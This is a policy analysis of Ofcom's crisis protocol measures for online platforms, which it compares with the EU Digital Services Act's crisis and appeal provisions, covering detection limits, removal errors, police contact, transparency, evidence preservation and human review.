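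Respondents also wanted Ofcom to say how big an increase in harmful posts counts as "significant". Ofcom refused, and told companies to compare the increase with their own normal levels. This is reasonable, since a thousand threats a day might be routine on one service and unheard of on another. But a company can count only the posts it detects. Suppose its software normally detects 80 of the 100 threats posted each day. An unfamiliar event then raises the number of threats to 400, of which the software detects only 30%. The company's count rises from 80 to 120, so a fourfold increase looks like a 50% increase. News reports or police warnings would reveal the difference, if the company had chosen to monitor them.

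Full Fact proposed a scale with five levels of severity. Ofcom preferred a single threshold, arguing that more levels would make the protocol complicated and slow to activate. Companies can still add their own stages, and would be wise to, because staff may put off declaring a crisis if their only other option is to do nothing.

### Objections about mistakes

Ofcom concedes that a company might write a protocol that puts speed ahead of accuracy, and that this could lead to the removal of permitted posts, including journalism and political speech. It says its measures don't recommend this. If a company did so anyway, Ofcom thinks the higher risk of mistakes would probably be proportionate, because crises are rare and the harm from illegal posts could be very serious.

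The argument that crises are rare is weaker for people caught up in one, who may never need information more than they do then. A crisis is also not necessarily short. Meta lowered its removal thresholds after the attack of 7 October 2023, and they were still low 65 days later, well within Ofcom's 90-day period. After 90 days, Ofcom expects companies to adapt their ordinary procedures to the "new normal", but the measures don't require them to restore their old thresholds.

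The company also largely decides whether it finds out about its mistakes. It must assess whether the protocol is still suitable, but Ofcom only suggests that it look at how accurate its systems were. Requiring it to label a random sample of removed posts would have added only a few hours of work.

### Police influence and secrecy

The measures do not let Ofcom or the government declare a crisis and take emergency powers over speech, as some members of the public feared they would. Under section 175 of the Act, a minister can direct Ofcom to make companies state publicly what they are doing about a threat to public safety or national security. A company that receives a notice must consider it when deciding whether there is a crisis, but it can conclude that there isn't one on its service.

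Others asked for limits on the police channel to protect privacy and due process. Ofcom replied that the channel exists for the police to give companies information about the crisis, and that requests for users' data must still go through the usual legal process. Information from the police can be valuable, as the New Zealand police's warning about the Christchurch video showed.

But police information can be wrong, and the police may have an interest in what stays up, such as when a video shows officers using force. A company is free to ignore what the police tell it through the channel. An outsider would need a record of what the police told the company and what it then removed to check whether it did. Ofcom only suggests that companies include details of their contact with outside partners in a review that they don't have to publish.

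The channel may also open late. A company doesn't have to set it up until it has determined that a crisis is happening or likely, and Ofcom estimates that this takes one or two days of staff time. Information from the police is one of the warning signs that might lead to that decision, so a sensible company would agree on names and phone numbers beforehand.

Several groups asked for public notice when a company activates its protocol, and for companies to be required to publish or submit their reviews. Ofcom objected that reviews may contain commercially sensitive information and that collecting them all would be a burden. It can contact a company during a crisis to ask whether the protocol is active. This lets Ofcom find out about events like the 2024 delay, but researchers would still not know the activation dates.

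### What became of two proposals from 2025

Ofcom proposed the crisis measures as part of a larger package in *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025). It also proposed that services keep possibly illegal posts out of recommendations until someone has reviewed them, and that human moderators be available whenever users can livestream. Open Rights Group criticized the proposals as "a new wave of censorship for video platforms" in *The Online Safety Act is Coming for Livestreaming*.

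Ofcom appears to have kept a narrower version of the recommendation proposal. Its *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, announces that certain services should remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* describes this as taking more precautions before recommending content to children. The announcement lists no equivalent measure for adults. During a riot, companies would then have to decide whether to keep recommending a suspected call for violence to adults while it awaits review. Ofcom expects the new measures to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament agrees, according to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*.

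It is less clear what happened to Ofcom's proposal that platforms have moderators on hand for livestreams. In June 2026 Ofcom was still considering it and had set aside a new number for it in the code. November's list of main decisions doesn't mention it, which suggests that Ofcom has not adopted it, though it may have been either rejected or postponed. The Society for Computers & Law reports that Ofcom did not go ahead with rules on children's livestreaming because the government plans to ban under-16s from social media, but those rules were meant to protect children who stream, while the moderator proposal covered livestreams more generally.

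### The EU's crisis rules

The Digital Services Act has two crisis provisions. Article 36 lets the European Commission order very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to respond to a crisis. Once a board of national regulators recommends action, the Commission can require a company to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, take proportionate measures of its own choosing against that contribution, and report back.

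Under Article 48, the Commission and the companies can draw up voluntary crisis protocols in advance. These can include displaying official information prominently, naming a contact person and putting more staff on moderation.

| | Ofcom's measures | Article 36 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there is a crisis | Each company | The Commission, on the board's recommendation | Whoever the protocol names |
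| Type of threat | Public safety in the UK, linked to certain illegal or harmful content | Public security or public health in the EU or significant parts of it | Public security or public health |
| Longest duration | 90 days | Three months, with a possible extension of up to three more | Set in the protocol |
| Must a person review posts? | No | No, unless the company chooses this | No, unless the protocol includes it |
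| Publication | Not required | The Commission publishes its decision | The protocol must provide for a public report |

The EU's and Ofcom's definitions of a crisis would cover different events, though Ofcom says it took the EU's into account and that its own complements it. A pandemic could qualify in the EU without any rise in illegal posts. A riot in a single city could qualify in Britain but might be too local to threaten a "significant part" of the Union. Ofcom's crisis measures also don't include a provision for official information, as the EU's do. Civil society groups asked Ofcom to add one, and it pointed to its separate recommendations on media literacy.

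The more important difference is who can decide that a crisis response is needed. In Britain the company decides, so it can respond within minutes, but it can also conclude that nothing extraordinary is happening. The Commission can overrule a reluctant company, but only after national regulators have made a recommendation and the Commission has adopted a formal decision. That process could work for a war or an epidemic, but a rumour about a stabbing would probably do its damage before the process was complete.

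Article 36 was not a practical option for the Commission after the Hamas attack of October 2023, because the board did not start work until February 2024. The Commission instead used its ordinary powers to send X, Meta and TikTok formal requests for information about illegal content and disinformation. It had not used Article 36 by the end of 2024, so we have no evidence from those years of how fast the procedure would be.

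### Other regions and lost evidence

Both sets of rules protect the public at home, so fighting in eastern Congo triggers neither unless it creates a danger in Britain or the EU. That is a normal limit on a regulator's powers, but it affects how a global company uses its staff. If a riot in England and a massacre in Congo happen in the same week, a company with one team of crisis specialists has a legal reason to put England first. In 2022 Access Now and other digital rights groups published a declaration of principles that called on platforms to treat crises fairly and consistently wherever they occur, but no regulator can enforce it.

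The groups also wanted platforms to preserve removed material that might be evidence of human rights abuses. Faster removal makes this more urgent, because software can delete a witness's video before an investigator knows it exists. Ofcom says companies and the police must decide under existing law what to keep and for how long. Ofcom also says it has no general power to make companies hand material over. This does little for a journalist or an international court, particularly if the country's own police are suspected of the abuses.

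A company could hide a video from the public and keep a sealed copy for investigators. It would then be storing footage of people's deaths, perhaps for years, which is a reason to strictly limit access and set a date for reviewing each copy. Deleting the footage immediately would avoid the risks of storing it, but could destroy irreplaceable evidence.

### Where a person has to decide

Ofcom's crisis measures require each protocol to have a team that includes senior staff, but they don't require a person to look at any particular post. A company could therefore follow the code while software made every decision about individual posts, as it did with the three UK riot posts until the Oversight Board stepped in. Ofcom says the measures don't require companies to rely solely on automation or to lower their usual safeguards. Companies must also monitor, deploy, record and review, but they can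 do all of this on time and still make poor decisions.

The clearest requirement for human judgement is in Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which is not specific to crises. It requires platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. For users in the EU, this should rule out automatic rejections like the one in the Al-Shifa hospital case. But "supervision" is vague. It could mean that a person reads each appeal, or that someone checks a sample at the end of the week. The difference would be enormous during a surge, and even careful reading of every appeal helps only the users who complain.

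The livestream proposal would have involved a human moderator earlier, while an attack was still under way. The moderator would still have needed an alert to find the right stream, and neither software nor viewers raised one during the Christchurch broadcast.
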